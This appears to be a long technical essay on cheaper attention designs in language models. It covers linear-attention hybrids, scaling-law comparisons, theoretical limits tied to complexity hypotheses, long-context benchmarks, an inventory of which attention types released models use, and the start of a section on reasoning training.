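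The hybrid's advantage partly disappeared in post-training, when Ai2 taught the models to reason and follow instructions. After training on long reasoning examples, the hybrid scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU but 3.4 points lower on the 2024 AIME. Ai2 had developed its training examples for Olmo 3, and Nathan Lambert, who led post-training, suggests in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that a different architecture may need different ones.

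Immature software was another problem. A linear layer updates the same matrix for every token, so small rounding errors can build up. The settings that prevented this cut the hybrid's speed at 32,000 tokens from 1,499 to 654 tokens per second per chip, about half of Olmo 3's 1,247. Later software improvements recovered much of the difference.

### Do hybrids need less training compute?

To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, linear models and hybrids on identical data, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights. For each kind of model, they fitted a scaling law

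$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *L* is the prediction error, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The exponents α and β, unrelated to the gates above, determine how quickly more weights or data reduce the error.

When they fitted all five parameters freely, the uncertainty was too large to separate the architectures. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for all models. In this fit, *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The difference looks small, but because the exponent is also small, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to bring the data term down to the same level:

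$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$$

Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens to reach a given error at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion, though the larger model is 70 times the size of any in the fit. Their projection for total compute is less certain. At $10^{22}$ operations, they project that the hybrid's error is 0.042 lower, but the confidence interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

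Merrill and colleagues attribute the saving to the wider range of computations that hybrids can represent. If predicting text consists of many separate skills, a model that can represent more of them should need fewer examples. In their simplified theory, this lowers the coefficients of the scaling law but leaves the exponents unchanged, and the fitted exponents were indeed too similar to tell apart. A hybrid would then learn more from each token, but additional data would improve it at the same rate.

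The choice of linear layer again made a large difference. At 1 billion weights, a hybrid with Mamba-2 had an error of 0.770 bits per byte, compared with 0.682 for the transformer and 0.669 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. A model with only Mamba-2 layers had an error of 2.39. This is so high that a problem with the implementation or settings seems likely, especially since Nvidia's Nemotron-H uses Mamba-2 in most of its layers and performs well.

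### What the fixed-size memory contributes

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, found little sign that the linear layers in hybrids carry information from far back in a text, which could have explained any advantage hybrids have on long texts. They compared a full-attention model with six hybrids. In each hybrid, every second layer used either a sliding window (128, 512 or 2,048 tokens) or a linear design (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet). They trained all the models on the same mixture of short and long texts, with a context of 16,000 tokens.

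On ordinary text, the seven designs had almost the same error. On long texts they differed widely early in training, but the differences shrank as training continued. Qiao and colleagues then limited parts of the trained hybrids to about the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the efficient layers, including Gated DeltaNet, hardly changed the error on long texts, while limiting the full-attention layers raised it sharply. They also tested after each layer whether a simple classifier could identify a fact planted far back in the text. The classifier's accuracy rose almost entirely at the full-attention layers.

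The type of efficient layer affected how quickly the full-attention layers learned to retrieve. The hybrid with windows of 2,048 tokens was the slowest, probably because it could predict most words without looking further back. With windows of 128 tokens, the full-attention layers had to learn retrieval sooner. Removing position encoding from the full-attention layers helped further. At 0.66 billion weights, the 128-token hybrid scored 52.9 on RULER at 16,000 tokens without this encoding and 46.1 with it, compared with 47.2 for full attention.

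Merrill and colleagues credit the linear layers for Olmo Hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 on long texts. These results suggest that Olmo 3's windows may instead have slowed its learning, since they are even larger than the ones that caused a delay here. But Olmo 3 trained on about 6 trillion tokens, by which point the delay should have mattered much less.

Qiao and colleagues' models were also small, with at most 0.66 billion weights and about 100 billion training tokens, and they didn't test Kimi Delta Attention. Half of the layers in their main experiments used full attention, so storing information about distant text in the linear layers would have helped little. In a model with three or more linear layers for each full-attention layer, the linear layers may have to store more of that information.

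Linear layers can also help retrieval without storing the distant information themselves. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined hybrids that already retrieve successfully and found that early linear layers encode which token is at each position, while others largely determine the query that full attention uses to find and fetch the information.

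## What cheaper attention loses: proofs and tests

Linear attention stores less about the past than full attention does, and sparse attention reads less of it. Researchers have tried to prove which tasks these limits make impossible. In October 2026, an assumption behind many of their proofs turned out to be false, so part of the theory now needs a different basis. Benchmarks measure what models lose on less extreme tasks, where full attention also has weaknesses.

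### Copying from a fixed-size memory

Suppose a model reads a random string of *L* tokens and then has to repeat it. If its memory has a fixed size, it has to write the copy from that memory alone. Two strings that leave the memory in the same state get the same answer, so a memory with |*S*| possible states allows at most |*S*| different answers. A vocabulary of *D* tokens allows $D^L$ strings. This gives the limit that Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024):

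$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A memory of *b* bits has $2^b$ states, so it can distinguish at most $2^b$ strings. Correctly copying at least half of all strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols therefore takes at least $L\log_2D-1$ bits. This limit applies to Mamba, the delta rule and every other way of updating a fixed-size memory.

This limit also leaves a lot of room. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random token takes 15.6 bits. A 128 × 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers, the memory of one linear-attention head, can hold about 16,800 such tokens. A model with 32 heads in each of 24 linear layers has 768 of these matrices, enough for almost 13 million tokens. So lack of space is unlikely to explain why Falcon Mamba, the purely linear model in the previous section, did so badly on retrieval at 16,000 tokens.

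Jelassi and colleagues found that learning to use the space is harder than providing it. They trained models with about 160 million weights to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, the longest of which take only about 1,400 bits to store. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as transformers to learn the task. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

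A transformer can copy with just two layers. The first gives every position a record of the last *n* tokens. The second finds where the same *n* tokens occur in the original and outputs the token that follows them. To copy "b a c a d" with *n* = 2, a model that has just written "c a" finds "c a" in the original and writes "d". With *n* = 1, it would find "a" in two places, one followed by "c" and the other by "d", and the match wouldn't determine which to write.

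The method fails only if some sequence of *n* tokens occurs twice, which for random strings has a probability below $L^2/D^n$. For 300 random letters and *n* = 5, this is less than 1%. Trained transformers seem to use a similar method, because they made copying errors when the strings contained long repeated passages. The method needs a KV cache that grows with the string, but the counting argument shows that no model could copy with much less memory.

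Pretrained models differ in the same way. The transformer Pythia was much better than Mamba models of similar size at finding one person's number in a phone book given in the context, although the Mamba models predicted text better.

### Can any method avoid the quadratic cost?

Sparse attention keeps every token, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it. It saves work by making fewer comparisons, so the relevant limits are on running time. Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved in 2023 that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can closely approximate attention on every input of *n* tokens in $n^{2-q}$ steps, for any fixed *q* above zero. Their proof covers only extremely small errors. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to any useful accuracy. If all values lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm that always outputs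 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Under the same assumption, no algorithm that fast can guarantee a smaller error.

The proof uses attention to find similar vectors. Given *n* red and *n* blue vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether any red vector lies within a distance *t* of a blue one. Checking all pairs takes about $n^2$ steps. The proof turns the red vectors into queries and the blue ones into keys, so that closer pairs get higher scores. It then adds dummy keys that score slightly below a pair at distance *t*. Blue keys have a value of 1 and dummies a value of 0. The output for a query is close to 1 if a blue vector lies within distance *t*, because that key receives almost all the weight, and close to 0 otherwise, because the dummies do. Even an approximation with an error of 0.49 is accurate enough to distinguish these cases, so a fast approximation of attention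 would also find close pairs quickly.

For one key to outweigh *n* others, its score must exceed theirs by more than the natural logarithm of *n*, which is about 14 for a million tokens. If the scores are too small for that, algorithms that take little more than *n* steps can approximate attention almost perfectly. But trained models need sharp attention. In the earlier example of a planted fact, two tokens received 96.6% of the weight.

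Haverbeck and colleagues also considered an algorithm that can spend a long time organising the KV cache before a query arrives. In the worst case, it still needs nearly *n* steps per query. Selecting a small set of tokens that contains most of the weight also takes nearly *n* steps in the worst case, even when a single token has nearly all of it. The indexers of DeepSeek and MiniMax are consistent with this limit, since they scan the whole text and reduce the work only by a constant factor. If the assumption holds, a tree search that takes about log *n* steps must miss important tokens on some inputs.

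Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, applied this reasoning to a task instead of an operation. The task is to find the least similar pair among *n* short documents, each represented by a list of its keywords. Under the same assumption, no algorithm can do this in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps. A single attention head with small feed-forward networks can decide whether any pair is less similar than a given threshold. A model that takes only $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps must fail on large enough inputs, whether it uses sparse attention, Mamba or an architecture not yet invented. A chain of thought could make up for this only if it were long enough to make the total computation nearly quadratic again.

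### The assumption fell in October 2026

These proofs assume the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). It concerns the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a logical formula, where each clause mentions at most *k* variables. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. Under SETH, no method can do much better for large *k*, because for every ε above zero there is a *k* for which the problem takes at least $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

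October 2026 was a bad month for such hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two others, on finding three numbers that sum to zero and on shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Their algorithm did not speed up the satisfiability problem. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that did. For any fixed *k*, these take

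$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so SETH is false. The theorems about attention remain correct as "if SETH, then" statements, but on their own they no longer rule anything out.

Most of their content may survive, because SETH connects to attention through the Orthogonal Vectors (OV) problem. The problem is to decide, given two lists of *N* vectors of zeros and ones, whether some pair, one from each list, has a dot product of zero. To turn a formula into this problem, we split its *n* variables into two halves, each of which has $2^{n/2}$ possible settings. We give each setting a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when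 no clause has a 1 in both vectors, which makes the dot product zero. Since *N* is $2^{n/2}$, solving OV in $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps would solve the formula in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)n}$ steps.

A faster method for formulas doesn't give a faster one for OV, because an arbitrary list of vectors may not come from a formula. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the new algorithms are not known to speed up OV. The conjecture that OV needs nearly $N^2$ steps, even for vectors with only a constant multiple of log *N* entries, is still open.

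Alman and Yu proved that one attention head with small feed-forward networks can solve OV, so if the OV conjecture is true, computing attention exactly must take nearly quadratic time, even if SETH is false. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, also derived their limits through OV and a related problem. The result about coarse approximation relies on the difficulty of finding approximately closest pairs, which Aviad Rubinstein derived from SETH. But Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed in 2019 that a version of that problem is equivalent to OV, so this result probably doesn't need SETH either.

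Some evidence for the OV conjecture also doesn't depend on any hypothesis. Chukhin proved that solving OV on vectors somewhat longer than log *N* takes at least $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates in circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. Ordinary computers are not restricted to such circuits, so a faster algorithm remains possible.

Even if someone found one, attention might not get any faster in practice. The new algorithm for finding three numbers that sum to zero takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps instead of $n^2$. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% before any overhead. The satisfiability algorithms are further from use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that one class of them gains nothing below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

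### What full attention can't track

Full attention also has a theoretical weakness in what researchers call state tracking. For example, a model might have to work out where each of five cups ends up after someone shuffles them by swapping two at a time. Each swap acts on the result of the one before. Ai2 gives the position on a chessboard as another example.

A transformer processes all the swaps in parallel, and only its layers run one after another. It can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. Since the number of layers is fixed, any transformer that has to answer immediately will fail on a long enough series of swaps. The proof of this assumes that two classes of circuits, TC0 and NC1, are different. Current models have enough layers for 20 rounds, but they also have to learn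 this method in training, which may be why the transformer in the Olmo Hybrid experiments failed so quickly.

Linear layers update their memory one token at a time, which suits state tracking, but not every update rule can track state. Under the delta rule with a unit-length key, a layer multiplies the value stored under that key by 1 − β before writing the new value. If the writing strength β is between 0 and 1, the old value can stay the same or shrink but can't change sign. This matters even for parity, which means tracking whether the text so far contains an even or odd number of 1s. The simplest solution is to store a number and flip its sign at every 1, which requires β = 2.

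Counting in cycles longer than two takes a rotation instead of a flip. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, obtained one from Kimi Delta Attention by letting β go up to 2 and the forgetting gates go down to −1. For example, with β = 2, gates of −1 and 1, and a key of (1, 1)/√2, the update is

$$\left(I-2kk^{\top}\right)\text{Diag}(-1,1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

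This turns the stored vector by 90 degrees. Four updates return it to its starting position, so the layer can count in fours. One such layer can also track any shuffle of three or four cups. Siems and colleagues proved that, under certain stability conditions, one layer is not enough for five cups, but that three layers are enough. Gated DeltaNet needs at least two layers to count in cycles longer than two, because its single gate per head can't produce a rotation.

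In practice, small errors can build up over a long series of updates, since linear layers have no good way to correct them. The extended version also performed only about as well as standard Kimi Delta Attention on ordinary language modelling, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens.

A hybrid can feed the result of one kind of layer into the other. Suppose a program reassigns a file name many times and then opens the file. A linear layer can track the reassignments to find which file the name now refers to. A full-attention layer can then use that result as its query to fetch the file's contents from far back in the text. Neither kind of layer does both jobs well, so only the hybrid reliably solved the combined task in the Olmo Hybrid experiments.

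### Why ordinary text is easier than the worst case

The proofs concern the hardest possible inputs, and a random string is the hardest to copy because nothing in it is predictable. The billion-weight models in the Olmo Hybrid study had an error of about 0.67 bits per byte, or roughly 3 bits for a four-byte token, compared with 15.6 bits for a random token. A model that stored only what it couldn't predict would have room for about five times as much ordinary text as random text.

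The hard inputs for sparse attention are also artificial, consisting of vectors with no pattern to guide a search. In a trained model, neighbouring tokens often matter together and related keys tend to resemble each other, so an indexer can rule out most of the text with little compute. Training can also adapt the keys to the indexer. Haverbeck and colleagues accept that fast methods can work well on typical inputs, but argue that these methods have to exploit some structure in the input and so can't offer a guarantee for all inputs.

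The limits are most likely to matter for tasks that require comparing every part of the input with every other part, which few benchmarks test. One example is finding two contradictory statements in ten thousand documents when a keyword search wouldn't find them.

### How the long-context tests work

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides a sentence in a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Good models now find it almost every time, even at lengths where they do poorly on other tasks. The test is easy because the model needs just one fact and can usually find it by matching words in the question to words in the sentence.

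RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) adds harder variants. Some hide several needles or many similar decoys. In others, the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments, list the most frequent words or answer a question from one of many paragraphs. Every model in the original study supported at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half did well at that length. RULER's tasks are mostly synthetic, and models can still solve many of them by matching words. Developers also report results on different subsets of the tasks, so scores are hard to compare across papers.

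NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removes the words shared by the question and the text. The text might mention that Marta's flat overlooks the Sagrada Família, and the question might be which character has been to Barcelona. To find the sentence, the model has to connect the Sagrada Família with Barcelona while it searches. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell to less than half their short-text scores. These models are now old, and each question requires finding only one fact.

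In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a story about a lighthouse. The model must then reproduce one of the responses, such as the third story. Matching words finds all the stories, so the model also has to track their order. The score measures how similar the answer is to the correct text, from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.59 doesn't mean that 59% of the answers were right. MRCR doesn't test whether the model can draw any conclusion from what it finds.

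Kubicek and colleagues developed PaperTrail, a test that comes closer to this. Models must find and connect facts across scientific papers they haven't seen before. The researchers report that their sparse attention method achieves accuracy similar to that of the original models at up to 10 million tokens.

### Advertised and usable context

DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that on MRCR with eight identical requests, the model scores above 0.82 at every tested length up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million. The decline starts beyond 128,000 tokens. The usable context for this kind of task is therefore perhaps a quarter of the advertised one. DeepSeek limited the context to 512,000 tokens in its own tests of V4 as a coding and search agent.

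The table shows results from the million-token versions of MRCR and CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use. All the models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

| Model | Reasoning effort | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | maximum | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | maximum | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | high | 83.3 | 56.5 |
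| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | none | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | maximum | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | none | 37.5 | 15.5 |

V4-Pro's 83.5 is probably an average over texts of many lengths up to a million tokens, since its score at a million was 0.59. A figure like this can hide most of the decline, and the same may be true of the other models' scores.

### Is cheap attention to blame?

Longer texts make retrieval harder for full attention too, and the softmax is one reason. Suppose the relevant token's score is 10 points higher than that of every other token. Its weight among *n* irrelevant tokens is then

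$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+n}$$

The relevant token's weight is 69% with 10,000 irrelevant tokens, 18% with 100,000 and 2% with a million. A model can compensate by making its scores sharper, but it has to learn to do so. Sparse attention can help here. If the indexer includes the relevant token among the 2,048 it selects, that token's weight is 91%, however long the text is. This might explain why some sparse models slightly outscored their full-attention counterparts on long texts.

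Long inputs can also hurt performance without distracting the model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues gave five models mathematics, programming and question-answering tasks padded with irrelevant text. As the input grew, performance fell by 14% to 85%, even when the models could retrieve the relevant information perfectly and the input was well within their official limits. It also fell when the padding was only blank space, and when the researchers masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the relevant tokens. Cheaper attention can't be the cause, because one of the five, Llama 3.1 8B, uses full attention in every layer. Models may struggle because they see few training tasks in which the relevant text is so far from the answer. Asking the model to repeat the relevant passages before solving the problem helped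 somewhat, because it moved them close to the answer.

Comparisons between otherwise similar models also suggest that, at moderate lengths, attention that uses less compute adds little to the accuracy lost as contexts grow. At 128,000 tokens, MiniMax's converted sparse model roughly matched its full-attention model on RULER. The full-attention model had scored almost 8 points higher at 8,000 tokens than it did at 128,000, even before its training on longer texts, so its decline with length was much larger than the gap between the two models. Olmo Hybrid overtook Olmo 3 at 8,000 tokens, and Ai2 found that its lead grew with length. However, RULER doesn't test every ability, and MiniMax found that an earlier model with mostly linear attention lost accuracy on multi-step reasoning.

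There is no such comparison for DeepSeek-V4 at a million tokens, because nobody has published results for a version with full attention. Its merged cache entries could blur the differences between eight similar passages. However, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that reasoning raised V4-Pro's MRCR score from 44.7 to 83.3 with the same attention and the same compression. Each reasoning token makes a new query and can select different entries, so the model gets many more chances to find the right passage. The higher score suggests that most of what the model missed without reasoning was still in the cache.

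## Which kinds of attention released models use

Among models with a published design, full attention in every layer was standard until 2023 and is now the exception. Developers have not settled on a replacement, and some have gone back to full attention after trying one.

### A count of 58 models

Tan and colleagues listed the attention designs of 59 releases from 14 model families between 2022 and 22 September 2026. They relied mainly on official papers, model cards and configuration files. Models released together count once if they share an attention design, while later versions count separately. The table groups 58 of the releases by the layers they contain. It leaves out Kimi k1.5 because Moonshot has not separately documented that model's attention. Latent attention counts as full attention here, because each token can still attend to every earlier one.

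| Layers in the model | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 | 2026, to 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Sliding windows only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows or chunks, plus full attention | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Mostly or only sparse or compressed attention | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Linear layers, plus full or sparse attention | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 6 | 25 | 27 |

The share of models with full attention in every layer fell from five in six to about half, and then to less than a fifth. Correcting one date makes the fall slightly steeper. Tan and colleagues date MiniMax's M2 to May 2026, when its technical report appeared, but according to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), MiniMax had already explained the model's design in October 2025.

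Tan and colleagues picked the models by hand and didn't weight them by use, so these shares don't reflect how widely each kind of attention is used. Families with frequent releases also count for more. Six of the nine models with linear layers in 2026 belong to the Qwen family from Alibaba, where Tan and colleagues work. Counting only the newest design in each family avoids this overcounting and gives a similar result, with 11 of the 14 families now using attention that takes less compute than full attention in at least some layers.

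The other three are Mistral, K2 and MiniCPM. MiniCPM adopted sparse attention in 2025 and combined it with linear layers in February 2026, but its small models from September 2026 use full attention throughout.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention, and left it again

MiniMax has explained its design changes in unusual detail. MiniMax-01, from January 2025, and M1, from June 2025, had seven layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, for every full-attention layer. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports that in the company's tests on models with a billion weights, this combination did best among three linear hybrids and trained faster than hybrids with large sliding windows.

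M2 returned to full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The main difficulty was evaluation. The earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks that developers then used, such as MMLU and LongBench, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several steps. The team developed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other, unmeasured weaknesses. Harder tasks also take far more compute to measure reliably.

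Numerical precision was another concern, because linear attention was much more sensitive to rounding than full attention. Serious precision problems had occurred during M1's reinforcement learning.

The software was also less mature. Many linear designs spent most of their time waiting for memory, even in training. Two common ways of saving work when serving a model were harder to use as well:

- **Prefix caching.** With full attention, a server can reuse the stored keys and values when a long prompt comes back with text added. A linear layer keeps only its latest memory, so the server needs a copy saved at the right point in the text.
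- **Speculative decoding.** A fast draft model or module proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together. If it rejects some, full attention can delete their cache entries, but a linear layer has to restore an earlier state of its memory.

Sun thought all of these serving problems could be solved.

MiniMax published no scores for the multi-step weakness, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with another alternative, a hybrid that uses sliding windows in some layers. The last three rows show results after fine-tuning.

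| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, listing common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, listing common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from a language explained in the context | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
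| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |

After fine-tuning, full attention did better on seven of the 12 benchmarks, worse on four and the same on one, so Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, calls the result more nuanced than a simple win for full attention. The large gaps are at the long context lengths that agents use.

These results are weak evidence about hybrids trained from the start, because MiniMax added the windows to a model already trained with full attention. Sun found that the heads that retrieve distant text form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. M1's problems may also not apply to newer linear layers, because its Lightning Attention has the same update as RetNet, which did far worse than Gated DeltaNet in the tests of small hybrids described earlier.

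M3 followed in June 2026, with sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers and full attention in the other three. Lai and colleagues, including Sun, chose a form of sparse attention that keeps the softmax so that they could reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. It also keeps separate keys and values for every token, so a server can reuse or delete them as it would with full attention. MiniMax reports that, at a million tokens, M3 is more than 9 times as fast as its predecessor in prefill and more than 15 times as fast in decoding.

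MiniMax announced that sparse attention had matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities", without naming the exceptions. This comparison would still miss any weakness that only appears on tasks the company didn't test, as happened with the earlier hybrid.

### Kimi and Qwen use linear layers, DeepSeek compresses the cache

Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, uses linear attention in about three of every four attention layers. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of latent attention. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, uses Gated DeltaNet in the same proportion of layers. Raschka describes its version with 397 billion weights as repeating a group of four layers 15 times, for 45 linear layers and 15 with full attention. Alibaba kept this pattern in Qwen3.8, whose largest version has 2.4 trillion weights.

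So linear hybrids can perform well at a much larger scale than any controlled comparison has covered. We can't tell how much accuracy K3 and Qwen3.8 lose by using linear layers, because nobody has published a version of either model with full attention throughout.

Moonshot also solved one of the serving problems that had deterred MiniMax. It contributed code for prefix caching to the serving program vLLM. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the program saves snapshots of the linear layers' memory and copies a snapshot before extending it. Other hybrids of this kind can use the same code. According to Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3*, more than 90% of input tokens in programming work are already in its cache, and it charges $0.30 per million for these and $3.00 per million for the rest. Without prefix caching, repeated prefill could easily have cancelled the savings from linear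 attention.

DeepSeek uses no linear layers. Merging entries slows the growth of V4's cache, but it still grows with the text in nearly every layer, compared with only a quarter of the layers in K3.

Other companies now combine linear and sparse attention. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 11 of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one sparse layer for every three linear ones. Moonshot also combined the two in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. According to Raschka, it keeps K3's 69 linear layers, but each query in the other 24 now attends to at most 2,048 tokens.

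Tan and colleagues conclude that attention designs are diversifying rather than converging. The inventory as a whole fits that conclusion, but four model families have paired linear and sparse layers within a year, if we include MiniCPM's model from February.

### How much full attention is left

Tan and colleagues also compared 11 open-weight models that scored highly on 22 September 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks.

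| Model | Layers with full attention | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | all | none |
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | linear |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T and Qwen3.8-27B | one in four | linear |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 10 of 70 | sliding windows |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 of 60 | sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | none | linear and sparse |
| GLM-5.3 | none | sparse |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | none | compressed, about half of them sparse |
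| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none | sparse, two with only a window |

Released models arguably still rely on attention. Tan and colleagues note that all 11 models can retrieve stored entries from earlier in the text, using a softmax over queries and keys. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a partial exception, because beyond the last 128 tokens it can only read merged entries. No model in the full inventory relies on linear layers alone, but this is weaker evidence because the inventory's 14 families exclude purely linear models such as Falcon Mamba. No purely linear model reached the top 11, however.

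The counts also fit the opposite reading, that full attention is disappearing. Ten of the 11 models use it in about a quarter of their layers or fewer, and five of those don't use it at all. Replacing K3 with K3.1 Pro would raise the number without it to six. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate census of 140 models, in which the hybrids from 2026 kept attention over the whole text in a median of about a quarter of their layers.

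The change is smaller when measured by computation than by number of layers, however. Suppose M3's layers have the same shape as those in MiniMax's test model, where sparse attention needed 28.4 times fewer operations than full attention at a million tokens. M3's 57 sparse layers would then need about as many operations as two full-attention layers (57/28.4 ≈ 2), and its three full-attention layers would account for about 60% of the arithmetic in attention.

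Developers have mostly stopped letting every token attend to every earlier token in every layer, but their models can still look up particular passages. Chen and colleagues suggest that models are converging on hybrids because some tasks need both exact retrieval and a running summary. They call this a conjecture and note that their census is equally consistent with developers just trying to cut the cost of serving models.

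The models also differ in size, training data and reasoning effort, so the ranking doesn't show which design is best. But a model can still reach this group with full attention in every layer, as K2-Horizon does.

### What we know about Claude, GPT and Gemini

These counts leave out some of the strongest models, because the inventory of publicly documented designs has no entry for Claude, GPT or Gemini. When K3 came out, it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026).

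For Google and OpenAI, the evidence comes from their open-weight models. Google's Gemma 2, 3 and 4 all mix sliding windows with full attention. OpenAI's gpt-oss, from 2025, also uses sliding windows. This surprised Sun, whose team had tried a similar design without success. Both companies' commercial models may use different designs, since they run on different budgets and often have to handle longer texts. The inventory includes no Anthropic models.

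Prices don't show which kind of attention a model uses either, because the cost of a task also depends on the model's size, the number of tokens it writes and the company's profit margin. On the same index, K3 cost $0.95 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04, but they may use different kinds of attention. GLM-5.2, with sparse attention in every layer, cost $0.47, but it is also a much smaller model than K3.

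A higher price for long inputs does not reliably indicate that a model uses full attention. MiniMax charges more above 512,000 tokens for M3, whose attention is almost entirely sparse. Moonshot's announcement lists no such surcharge for K3, which has eight times as many full-attention layers as M3.

A long context also doesn't show that a company has replaced full attention. K3, DeepSeek-V4 and M3 all accept a million tokens, but each uses a different design. Full attention can handle such lengths too, as Ring Attention showed, if the developer is willing to use enough compute.

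## How more computation at inference improves answers

A language model can use extra computation on a problem in two ways. It can write a longer chain of thought before answering, or it can attempt the problem many times and submit only the best attempt. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) calls the first approach sequential and the second parallel. Both produce far more tokens than a direct answer, so both benefit from reducing the computation attention needs.

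### Learning to reason from checkable answers

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports the results but gives few details of the training. Four months later, DeepSeek published a full training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek took the base version of its V3 model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A solution earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the required format, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares the reward $r_i$ of each solution with those of the other solutions to the same problem:

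$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

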